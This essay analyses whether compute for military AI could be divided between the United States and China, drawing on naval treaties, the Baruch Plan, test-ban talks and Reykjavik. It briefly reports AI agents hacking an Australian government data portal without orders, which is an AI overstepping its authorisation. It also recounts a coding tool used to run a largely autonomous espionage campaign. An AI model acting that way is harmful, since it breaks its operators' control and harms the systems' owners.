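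They have a good case on models and engineers, which Sastry and colleagues also found hard to measure or restrict. Their case on chips is weaker because their own policy depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the tools to make them and access to them through the cloud. They cite two examples of how poorly governments enforce today's controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

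Leaks like these weaken a sales ban as well as a treaty. A treaty is harder to enforce in one respect, because it covers chips already inside a rival's borders, but it could allow inspectors there, which a sales ban cannot.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They conclude that Washington should apply its controls strictly while it can. If a deal would hold, the same estimates could support bargaining now, while Beijing still highly values access to American chips.

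They believe it would not. They claim that Beijing wants AI arms control so that it can cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They also claim that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

China's stated position is very different. In a 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese government warned that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for international cooperation on AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see that proposal as an attempt to write the rules in Beijing's favour.

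Public statements can't show whether Beijing would keep an agreement, but the evidence that it plans to cheat is also indirect. It consists mainly of China's conduct under trade agreements and past treaty violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. The claim about slowing others down is more plausible for some limits than for others. China might well welcome a run cap, which would mostly restrain American companies, but not a freeze on chip stocks, which would keep it far behind.

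If Beijing intended to cheat, it could break a rule about military use more easily than a limit on chips, because a government can change what its software does without building or moving anything.

### Making military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe think states should try to get AI out of the dead zone. They propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set and enforce common standards to make military AI systems recognisable. Military systems might carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and provide resources for compliance, while companies that stayed out could lose access to lucrative markets.

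Despite its name, the cartel would not need quotas, because all its members could follow the same standards and would have no ratio to negotiate. The standards alone would not limit how many military systems a state built, how capable they were or how much compute they used.

A watermark proves that a system is military, but a state could leave it off. Inspectors would therefore have to examine civilian systems to find hidden military ones, which is the intrusive search that the standards were supposed to avoid. Distinct hardware has a similar weakness, since an army could use the special chips in public and run other models on ordinary chips in secret. Marking military systems may also help a rival target them.

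Market penalties might deter a company that sells to many governments. They would have less effect on a state laboratory with one customer.

If the cartel did work, AI would become easy to distinguish but would remain highly integrated, like warships and aircraft. States have managed to limit both, and they agreed on ratios for warships. A standard that made military AI as recognisable as a battleship could therefore let states count it and later divide it. The cartel might be a first step towards shares, though Vaynman and Volpe propose it as an alternative to traditional arms control.

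### Forbidding particular uses

States could also ban specific acts, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or sending AI agents to attack another country's power grid. This too avoids having to divide compute, because the same acts are illegal for each side whether it holds 88 per cent of the chips or 12. The ban would leave everything else unlimited, including the growth of each side's compute and the use of AI to plan operations or find targets.

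A ban on use also constrains a state at a later stage than a compute limit does. Inspectors might discover extra chips months before a state could gain much from them, but a state that breaks a ban on use may already have caused serious harm by the time anyone notices. If AI gave that state a decisive advantage, its rivals could not punish it. Rules on use therefore offer little protection against one state gaining such an advantage, which is what people who think the prize is indivisible fear most.

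Bans are easiest to maintain when the forbidden act is dangerous for the state that commits it. A government has little to gain from letting software fire its nuclear missiles unsupervised, so it would probably keep a promise not to do so, even without inspectors. For the same reason, it gives up very little by making the promise, and its behaviour changes less than it would under a limit on something it wanted to do.

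Cyber operations are a much harder case. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to spy on about thirty organisations, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign autonomously, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. A ban would have to stop governments from doing something they find useful and expect to hide. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

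### Keeping humans in control of force

A broader rule would allow AI in any weapon or headquarters as long as a person controls the use of force. Two states with very different armies could both accept this rule, and neither would have to give up any chips. But it would not limit how many AI weapons they built or how capable those weapons were.

The effect of requiring human control depends on what control means. If one officer approves 600 targets in an hour, each gets an average of six seconds. The officer has made every decision, but the AI system that compiled the list has had far more influence over the result. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell this officer from one who had studied each case.

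Requiring human approval also slows decisions. If approval takes a minute and the rival's system responds in a second, a commander in a fast battle will be tempted to skip it, especially if the rival seems to be doing so already. Two governments might both prefer to keep people in control and still abandon the rule in wartime because neither trusts the other to follow it. Dividing the chips differently wouldn't solve this commitment problem.

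Rules on military uses can be more precise for nuclear weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use them. That covers the final decision, but not the information behind it. An AI system could mistake a harmless signal for an incoming attack and leave a president a few minutes to respond, and the agreement would still be met because the president would make the decision.

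### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments took up AI again shortly before their September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges during talks on trade. According to Lonergan, US officials meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the two leading AI powers. This kind of transparency is easier to accept than inspections because reporting an incident reveals much less than admitting inspectors.

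At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. China's account of the leaders' meeting adds that AI must stay under human control.

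Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline could still help in some crises. American AI agents had already hacked into an Australian government data portal without orders from Washington. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that the two governments have no clear way to reassure each other. The channel addresses what Fearon calls private information by letting one side explain what happened before the other retaliates, though the other side would still have to believe the explanation.

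Lonergan calls the September measures confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. They have no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power, so she does not count them as arms control.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described the result in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower because it covers only major operations and could allow AI to run one after a person had started it.

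The Chinese wording is more general than either. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This statement doesn't mention military operations. Both governments could therefore claim to be keeping the understanding while following different rules. Neither has published a way to monitor or enforce it.

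Neither government has agreed to limit compute. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Shortly before the leaders met, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

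## Does indivisibility explain why arms control talks failed?

Rival powers divided their battleships by ratio in 1922, but several equally ambitious talks collapsed over the following decades. If indivisibility were the main reason, those talks should have been about things that nobody could split. Four questions help to test this: whether the sides could split what they were bargaining over, whether they could agree on how to measure it, whether they could trust each other to keep the deal as conditions changed, and whether they could check compliance. A failure points to indivisibility only if the answer to the first question is no.

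### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive naval plans. The navy took the largest part of Japan's budget, and neither Japan nor Britain could afford a race with the Americans (Fanning 1994, *Peace And Disarmament*). In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, which included battleships and any other warship above 10,000 tons except aircraft carriers (definition reprinted in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand).

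The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, Japan's limit was 315,000 tons, and no replacement ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

| Country | Limit (tons) | Ratio | Ships of 35,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
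| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |

Although a single battleship can't be usefully divided, a fleet can be divided well enough. If the United States and Japan each built up to the limit with the largest ships allowed, they would have 24 in total, and moving one ship between navies would change the split by about four percentage points.

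The delegates could also agree to measure fleets by tonnage, the weight of water a ship displaces. Fanning reports that they chose it because it was simple and because a ship's guns, armour, speed and age were usually related to it. The caps on the size of each ship and its guns kept fleets of equal tonnage from differing too much in strength.

Compliance was easier to check than with later treaties. The treaty created no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign naval attachés knew about, and each government had to tell the others when it started one. If a country cheated, its rivals would have time to start building too. The members also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years, so for a while they knew roughly what the future balance would be.

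Japan still wanted something in return for accepting three fifths of the American total. The signatories agreed not to build further fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that mutual limits would shrink the fleet that worried him most, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had two oceans to defend. If it kept two fifths of its tonnage in the Atlantic, it would have 315,000 tons left for the Pacific, exactly Japan's limit.

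Many American officers disliked the deal for this reason. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on ship design, had wanted to build up to 820,000 tons of capital ships and keep the island bases. The Navy complained afterward that it could no longer defend the Philippines. But Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, who led the American delegation, accepted only some of the board's advice, and President Harding wanted an agreement.

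The competition then moved to smaller ships. France had insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The treaty therefore capped each smaller warship at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. Cruisers, fast ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked trade, had normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. The new "treaty cruisers" were built up to the limit. Cruisers mattered more once nobody could build battleships, though the treaty was not the only reason they grew larger, because American planners had drawn up a 10,000-ton design in 1920.

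### Cruisers in 1927

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to limit these smaller ships. The American delegates proposed applying the 5:5:3 ratio to total cruiser tonnage, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. The British would accept the ratio for heavy cruisers with eight-inch guns, but not for light cruisers, which would have six-inch guns and weigh no more than 7,500 tons. They said they needed 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light.

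Geography explains much of this. The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large ships that could cross it without refuelling. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes, so it preferred a larger number of smaller ships. Admiral Jellicoe told the conference that the battle fleet needed 25 cruisers, which left 45 to protect trade. With 12 of those refuelling or under repair at any time, 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or one for about every 2,500 miles.

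These preferences meant that equal tonnage and equal numbers of ships were different outcomes, and each government could call its own version parity. Suppose both sides had 400,000 tons, the most the Americans would accept in July. The United States could build 40 ships of 10,000 tons and Britain 53 of 7,500 tons, so a 50:50 split by tonnage would be 43:57 by number. If each side instead built 40 ships of its preferred size, the Americans would have 57 per cent of the tonnage.

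Even a precise rule for warships would have left out other sources of naval power. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, thought equal navies would not mean equal sea power. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a history of the US Navy's planning, reports that he thought so because Britain had a worldwide chain of bases and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. These ships could carry six-inch guns but not eight-inch ones, so limiting new cruisers to six-inch guns would have made the British merchant fleet more valuable in a war.

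The delegates were able to divide other things. They agreed on size limits, gun limits and ages for destroyers and submarines. The British and Japanese also worked out a compromise that would have given Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined and Japan 325,000, with heavy cruisers in a ratio of 12:12:8. The Americans turned it down because of the gun limit, Japan's larger share and a rule that let navies keep some older ships. Most of the British Cabinet disliked it too, and the conference ended without a treaty.

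Status made the dispute harder. The US General Board wanted a navy "second to none". Two navies can both be second to none only if they are equal, so any British advantage could look like a defeat. Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, complained that the Americans wanted parity for prestige. Japan's delegates disliked the word "ratio" so much that one joked about fining anyone who used it.

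Fanning blames the failure mainly on leaders who did not want a deal enough. President Coolidge refused to make significant concessions, and Prime Minister Baldwin took little interest in the talks. This is plausible, but we could say the same of almost any failed negotiation. A more specific difference Fanning reports is that the United States had a large battleship programme to give up in 1922 but little to trade in 1927, when Britain and Japan were ahead in cruisers.

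Events three years later are better evidence. The governments had concluded that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise, according to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*. The new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, and the new American president, Herbert Hoover, settled the outline of a cruiser deal themselves. Britain reduced its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then set separate limits for the two types of cruiser.

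| Cruiser limits in 1930 (tons) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, with eight-inch guns | 180,000 | 146,800 |
| Light, with six-inch guns | 143,500 | 192,200 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 |

Each country received more of the type it preferred, and their totals differed by less than 5 per cent. So cruisers were divisible in 1927 too, but the sides disagreed about how to measure each side's share and had little political reason to compromise.

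The London deal provoked a backlash in Japan. Opponents accused the government of giving in to the Americans and British, and a nationalist fatally shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties' limits on the number of ships ended in 1936.

### The atomic bomb in 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could help a country make a bomb. It would inspect suspicious sites, and no government could veto punishment for violations. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and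 destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its secret bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

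Neither side could trust the other to carry out its part of the deal. The United States could have delayed the last step for years by finding fault with the inspections. Even after destroying its bombs, it would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union could have refused inspectors once the American bombs were gone. This is a commitment problem, and the lack of ways to verify compliance made it worse.

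The process could have been divided into smaller steps, but the American advantage would not have shrunk in proportion. Suppose the United States had nine bombs and destroyed three each time the Soviet Union opened another third of its territory. After two steps, the United States would still have a monopoly, with three bombs that could destroy three cities. It would have given up two thirds of its bombs but much less than two thirds of its advantage.

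Of the four failures discussed here, this one comes closest to a dispute over an indivisible prize. But an earlier report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared for the US State Department proposed a way to divide the means of making new bombs. The international authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would have comparable plants and could respond. The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts each side's data centres within the other's reach for a similar reason.

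The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Three inspections or seven in 1963

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans and British therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

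In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote that he might accept two or three inspections a year, and the talks deadlocked over the number in January, according to the IAEA. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already said that about this many would be enough. President Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, down from an earlier demand of twelve to twenty. Dean's account in the US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* describes a short conversation in which the Soviet deputy foreign minister asked whether two or three would do.

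The Americans later came down to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union wouldn't go above three. This looks like an easy dispute to settle. In a message agreed with Prime Minister Macmillan, Kennedy told Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (US State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). In April, unnamed sources told the press that the Western governments had proposed a total for seven years, believed to be 30 inspections, or about 4.3 a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

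How much the gap between three and seven inspections mattered depended on how many secret tests there were to find. Suppose instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose sites at random. If one tremor was a secret test, they would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it with three inspections and a 10 per cent chance with seven. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven.

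Better instruments would reduce the number of suspicious tremors and make each inspection more useful. If one of only 14 tremors were a secret test, three inspections would have a 21 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 50 per cent chance. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, reported that the American government wanted seven inspections to deter tests below five kilotons, but argued that advances in detecting tremors had made its insistence on seven seem unwarranted.

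Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But this fear can't fully explain why three inspections were acceptable and five were not, since the Soviet Union could have restricted where inspectors went and what they saw on each visit.

Domestic politics explains more of the failure to agree on a comprehensive nuclear test ban than indivisibility does. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American editor who was carrying messages between him and Kennedy, that he had persuaded his government to accept three on-site inspections a year because he thought this would satisfy the Americans. When they asked for more, he felt they had made him look foolish. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where many members already thought seven inspections were too few.

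The governments avoided the problem by dividing the issue. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. It needed no inspections because each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Britain and the United States had offered a ban of this kind in August 1962.

### Missile defence in 1986

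President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons. According to the American record of their last session, the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), both sides' proposals would have cut long-range nuclear forces by half by the end of 1991 and removed the rest of the weapons each covered by the end of 1996.

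For the second five years, the American text initially eliminated ballistic missiles but not bombers, while the Soviet text eliminated all long-range nuclear arms. When Gorbachev pointed this out, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev said they could do it. The two leaders left many details to later negotiators, but their exchange showed that disagreement over which weapons to eliminate was not what prevented a deal.

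Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build a missile shield partly based in space. A 1972 treaty limited such defences, but the two governments disagreed about what testing it allowed. Both leaders were willing to commit to staying in the treaty for ten years, but Gorbachev also wanted to confine tests of the shield's space-based parts to laboratories during that time, and Reagan refused.

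Deep cuts in missiles would have made a shield more important. A shield that stopped nine out of ten missiles would let 1,000 through if an enemy fired 10,000, but only ten if it fired 100. Gorbachev feared that the Soviet Union would reduce its missiles while the United States prepared a defence against those that remained. Reagan replied that the missiles would be gone by the time the United States deployed a shield, and that the shield would protect both countries against a future madman. He also offered to share the technology.

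The disagreement was therefore about trust in the future. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet delegate, told the Americans that their proposal needed "an exceptional level of trust", according to the National Security Archive (2006), which published both sides' records.

There were many possible rules on testing between Gorbachev's and Reagan's. On 30 October, 18 days after the summit, the Soviet leadership discussed one that would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. Neither leader had proposed it at Reykjavík. According to Wikipedia's *Reykjavík Summit*, Jack Matlock, one of Reagan's advisers, later argued that even Gorbachev's laboratory rule would have had little effect on research at such an early stage.

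Reagan and Gorbachev each had political reasons to hold firm. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that conservatives were already attacking him. Gorbachev said people at home would call him a fool if he accepted space testing. In his diary, which Klein quotes, Reagan wrote that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI". Even if they had signed an agreement in Reykjavik, it might not have been carried out. The American military soon argued that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

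In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle medium-range missiles separately from SDI, and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them that December.

### What the failures have in common

The sides could have split most of what they were negotiating over, but each set of talks failed for at least one other reason.

| Talks | Could they split it? | Could they agree on a measure? | Could they trust the future? | Could they check? |
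|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Yes | Yes | For about a decade | Yes |
| Geneva, 1927 | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Bombs yes, a monopoly no | Not the main dispute | No | No |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Not on how many inspections were enough | Partly | Only above ground |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Yes | Yes, in outline | No | Left for later |

Other kinds of deadlock are easy to mistake for indivisibility, because in them too each side rejects every split that the other will accept. But when a good can't be split, better definitions and more flexible leaders don't create a division that both sides prefer to fighting or racing. The atomic monopoly of 1946 was close to indivisible, since one side either had the only bombs or it didn't.

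In a dispute over measurement, both sides may accept the same shares and still disagree because each counts in the unit that favors it. Negotiators can solve this by adopting a new unit or separate categories, as they did in 1930 when they set separate limits for heavy and light cruisers.

Leaders can also declare a good indivisible for reasons of status or domestic politics. The best sign of this is that their position changes while the good stays the same. Britain lowered its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty under a new government, and the Soviet Union softened its position on laboratories within three weeks. Such a declaration can still prevent a deal, because a leader who expects to lose office or a Senate vote over a compromise may be unable to make one. But political change can remove this obstacle, which it can't do when the good itself is indivisible.

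This set of cases is small and biased against finding indivisibility. Governments rarely hold a conference about something that neither side will consider dividing, so the most indivisible disputes may never reach one. All five talks also concerned weapons or tests, which are means of power. The things states use power to decide, such as who rules a country, may be harder to divide.

### Lamberth and Scharre's factors

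*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a broader review of past agreements by Lamberth and Scharre, reaches a similar result. It examines why some limits on weapons held and others did not, and it doesn't list divisibility among the factors. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments want a limit more when a weapon has little military value, or when people see it as inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising. Whether the limit can work then depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply with it, whether others can verify their compliance, and how many states have to join.

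Lamberth and Scharre find the comparison between nuclear and chemical weapons most telling. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while governments have widely condemned chemical weapons and only pariah states have occasionally used them. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, since nuclear weapons give their owners political power that chemical weapons do not. They conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable.

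The Washington treaty fits this view poorly, because it limited battleships, which admirals in 1922 considered their most valuable ships. A ratio may be easier to accept than a ban because each side keeps some of the weapon. If two navies each cut their battleships by a third, both shrink, but the ratio between them stays the same. High value is a bigger obstacle when an agreement would ban the weapon or change the balance between rivals.

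Clarity explains more of the difference between Washington and Geneva. Lamberth and Scharre find that simple bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They acknowledge that the United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated limits, but those treaties had only two parties and restricted production and development in peacetime. The Reykjavik summit had the same two advantages and still failed, so they make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

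They argue that states comply mainly out of fear that rivals will respond in kind, and that a treaty's legal status matters little. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. This is also relevant to a ratio, because that fear deters violations only if states can retaliate. Battleships took years to build, so states had time to respond, but a rival with a decisive advantage might leave no time.

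Lamberth and Scharre also warn that governments keep their options open when they don't know what a new technology will do. Reagan defended SDI partly on these grounds, and told Gorbachev that the United States might never build it because it could cost too much. Uncertainty about AI may have the same effect. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible could still refuse to give up the chance of building it first.

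### Which case compute resembles

Of these five cases, the cruiser talks of 1927 most resemble a negotiation over a compute ratio. Chips are easier to divide than cruisers, but each government could still choose the measure that made its own share look small. A split by number of chips can differ from a split by FLOP/s as much as a split by number of cruisers differed from a split by tonnage. A government could also turn civilian data centres to military use in a war, as Britain could with its merchant ships. If Salib is right that Beijing will reject permanent second place, parity would be a matter of prestige as well as security.

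The United States has the largest stock of chips today, so its position would resemble the one it held in 1922, when it had a large naval building programme to give up. Its offer to stop building helped the negotiators reach agreement then. It would have to make a similar offer on chips to get a ratio close to parity, but its export controls are meant to preserve its lead.

The two sides could follow the London treaty's example by setting separate limits for different kinds of compute, perhaps one for large clusters of chips suited to training and another for the chips that run finished models. They could then accept different shares of each, as Britain and the United States did with heavy and light cruisers. But chips can change roles more easily than cruisers could. After the treaty limits ended, Japan replaced the six-inch guns on its *Mogami*-class light cruisers with eight-inch ones,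 which took months in a dockyard. The owner of a suitable cluster could switch it from running models to training them by changing its software.

The cruiser comparison becomes less useful if one side fears that the other could gain a decisive advantage. Reykjavik is then a closer parallel for a limit on chips, because the limit would still allow algorithms to improve, just as Reagan's proposal would have allowed SDI testing outside the laboratory. The less compute each side had, the more a secret improvement in algorithms could matter. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same question as the Baruch Plan. The leading state would have to stop before it could be sure that its rivals had no secret programme, and those rivals would have to admit inspectors while the leader still had the best models and the knowledge to build better ones.

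## Where the comparison with territory fails for military AI

Land is the usual example of a good that states can divide, though some of the world's longest conflicts are over land that neither side will split. Fearon's line from 0 to 1 could be a strip of ground, with the border wherever the two sides choose to put it. A 60:40 ratio in chips looks like a similar border.

### How land becomes indivisible

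The political scientist Ron Hassner studies sacred places, such as the hilltop in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary. In his account, a place becomes indivisible when the people disputing it believe that splitting it would ruin its value, that its boundaries are fixed and that nothing else could replace it. To many believers, half of the hilltop would be worth far less than half as much as the whole, even though it would be easy to divide physically.

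Religious communities have often shared shrines despite their holiness, though rarely as equals. The politically dominant group usually controls the main site and lets others worship there. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* draws on cognitive and evolutionary studies of religion to argue that conflicts over sacred land are less hopeless than they look.

Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, studies how leaders justify their claims. *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) quotes her calling indivisible territory "a social construct". Leaders choose a justification because it helps them in bargaining. Some justifications, such as a right to the whole country, leave no room for the other side to have a claim too, and a leader who has relied on one can't easily compromise later. In 1937 a British commission proposed dividing Palestine on the grounds that "half a loaf is better than no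 bread". Arab leaders, who had demanded an independent state in the whole country, rejected the plan, and Zionist leaders were split over it.

Monica Duffy Toft argues that indivisibility and long time horizons may explain a good part of the violence since the end of the Cold War. Her example is Russia's two wars in Chechnya, which began in 1994 and 1999. Chechnya covers only about a thousandth of Russia's area, but Chechen nationalists saw it as their nation's homeland, and Russian leaders feared that if one region left, others would follow. Moving the border a few miles would not have addressed either concern.

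A time horizon is how far ahead a decision-maker counts gains and losses. Toft links nationalism and religious belief to infinite horizons, which make the costs of fighting look small. Suppose a piece of land is worth 1 a year and a war would cost each side 2, once. For leaders who look 20 years ahead, the land is worth 20, so each side's cost is a tenth of the prize and the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. For leaders who look 2,000 years ahead, the range is only 0.002 wide. Claims that a lead in AI would be permanent lengthen the time horizon in the same way.

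### The language of winning

Chips meet none of Hassner's conditions for indivisibility. Two states can split them without ruining them, and one H100 is as good as another. First place in AI is closer to a sacred site, because nobody can hold half of it and second place may be no substitute. But its boundaries are vague, since nobody has agreed on what counts as winning. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and worry that two rivals could each go to war expecting to win. In peacetime, the same vagueness might help, because two governments could each tell their voters that they are ahead.

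Political leaders have mostly talked about coming first in AI. In September 2026, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That view leaves little room for a divided outcome, such as one side holding a 60 per cent share. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this "arms race frame" turns AI into a zero-sum contest and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

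The autumn's diplomacy fits this description fairly well. Despite his language, Trump agreed to an AI dialogue with Xi later that month, and to human involvement in military decisions in November. But neither agreement limited the competition. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

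It is less clear that Beijing sees AI as a race to be first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the race narrative began as a fiction, that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race is between companies based mainly in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds the same rhetoric in China, though the paper focuses on the United States. Even if only Washington thinks in terms of winning, that could prevent a deal, since both sides have to accept one.

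Goddard's argument only partly applies to AI. If a small lead in chips decided everything, leaders who talked about winning would be describing the situation accurately, and gentler words would not make the prize easier to divide. If the contest is more gradual, the words themselves could be the obstacle, because a president who has promised victory would find it hard to present a smaller American share as a success. A new president, or a new way of describing the goal, could then make a compromise possible, as new leaders did for cruisers in 1930.

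### Copying a model

If A holds a province or a chip, B doesn't, but both can hold copies of the same trained model.

Copying a trained model is also fast. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over an hour, while training it may have taken tens of thousands of chips months.

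A side that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Suppose each copy needs eight chips. With 6 million chips, A can run 750,000 copies, and with 4 million, B can run 500,000. At first only A has the best model, so B runs a worse one. After B steals the best model, the ratio of copies is still 60:40, but both sides are running the same model.

How much this matters depends on the task. An army that wants to translate every message it intercepts needs many copies, so the chip ratio still limits it. A few copies might be enough to find one hidden flaw in an enemy's software, and for that purpose the theft would make the two sides equal.

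American export rules treat chips and models differently. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that tightened controls on chips and removed a control on exporting model weights, the parameters of a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control on weights belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce, so removing it changed little in practice, but it does show how heavily officials now rely on controlling chips.

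When states can't divide a piece of land, they sometimes govern it together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies the equivalent for AI, a single system that two nations own jointly. If the nations can't agree on what it should do, each may prefer to build its own, which could start an arms race.

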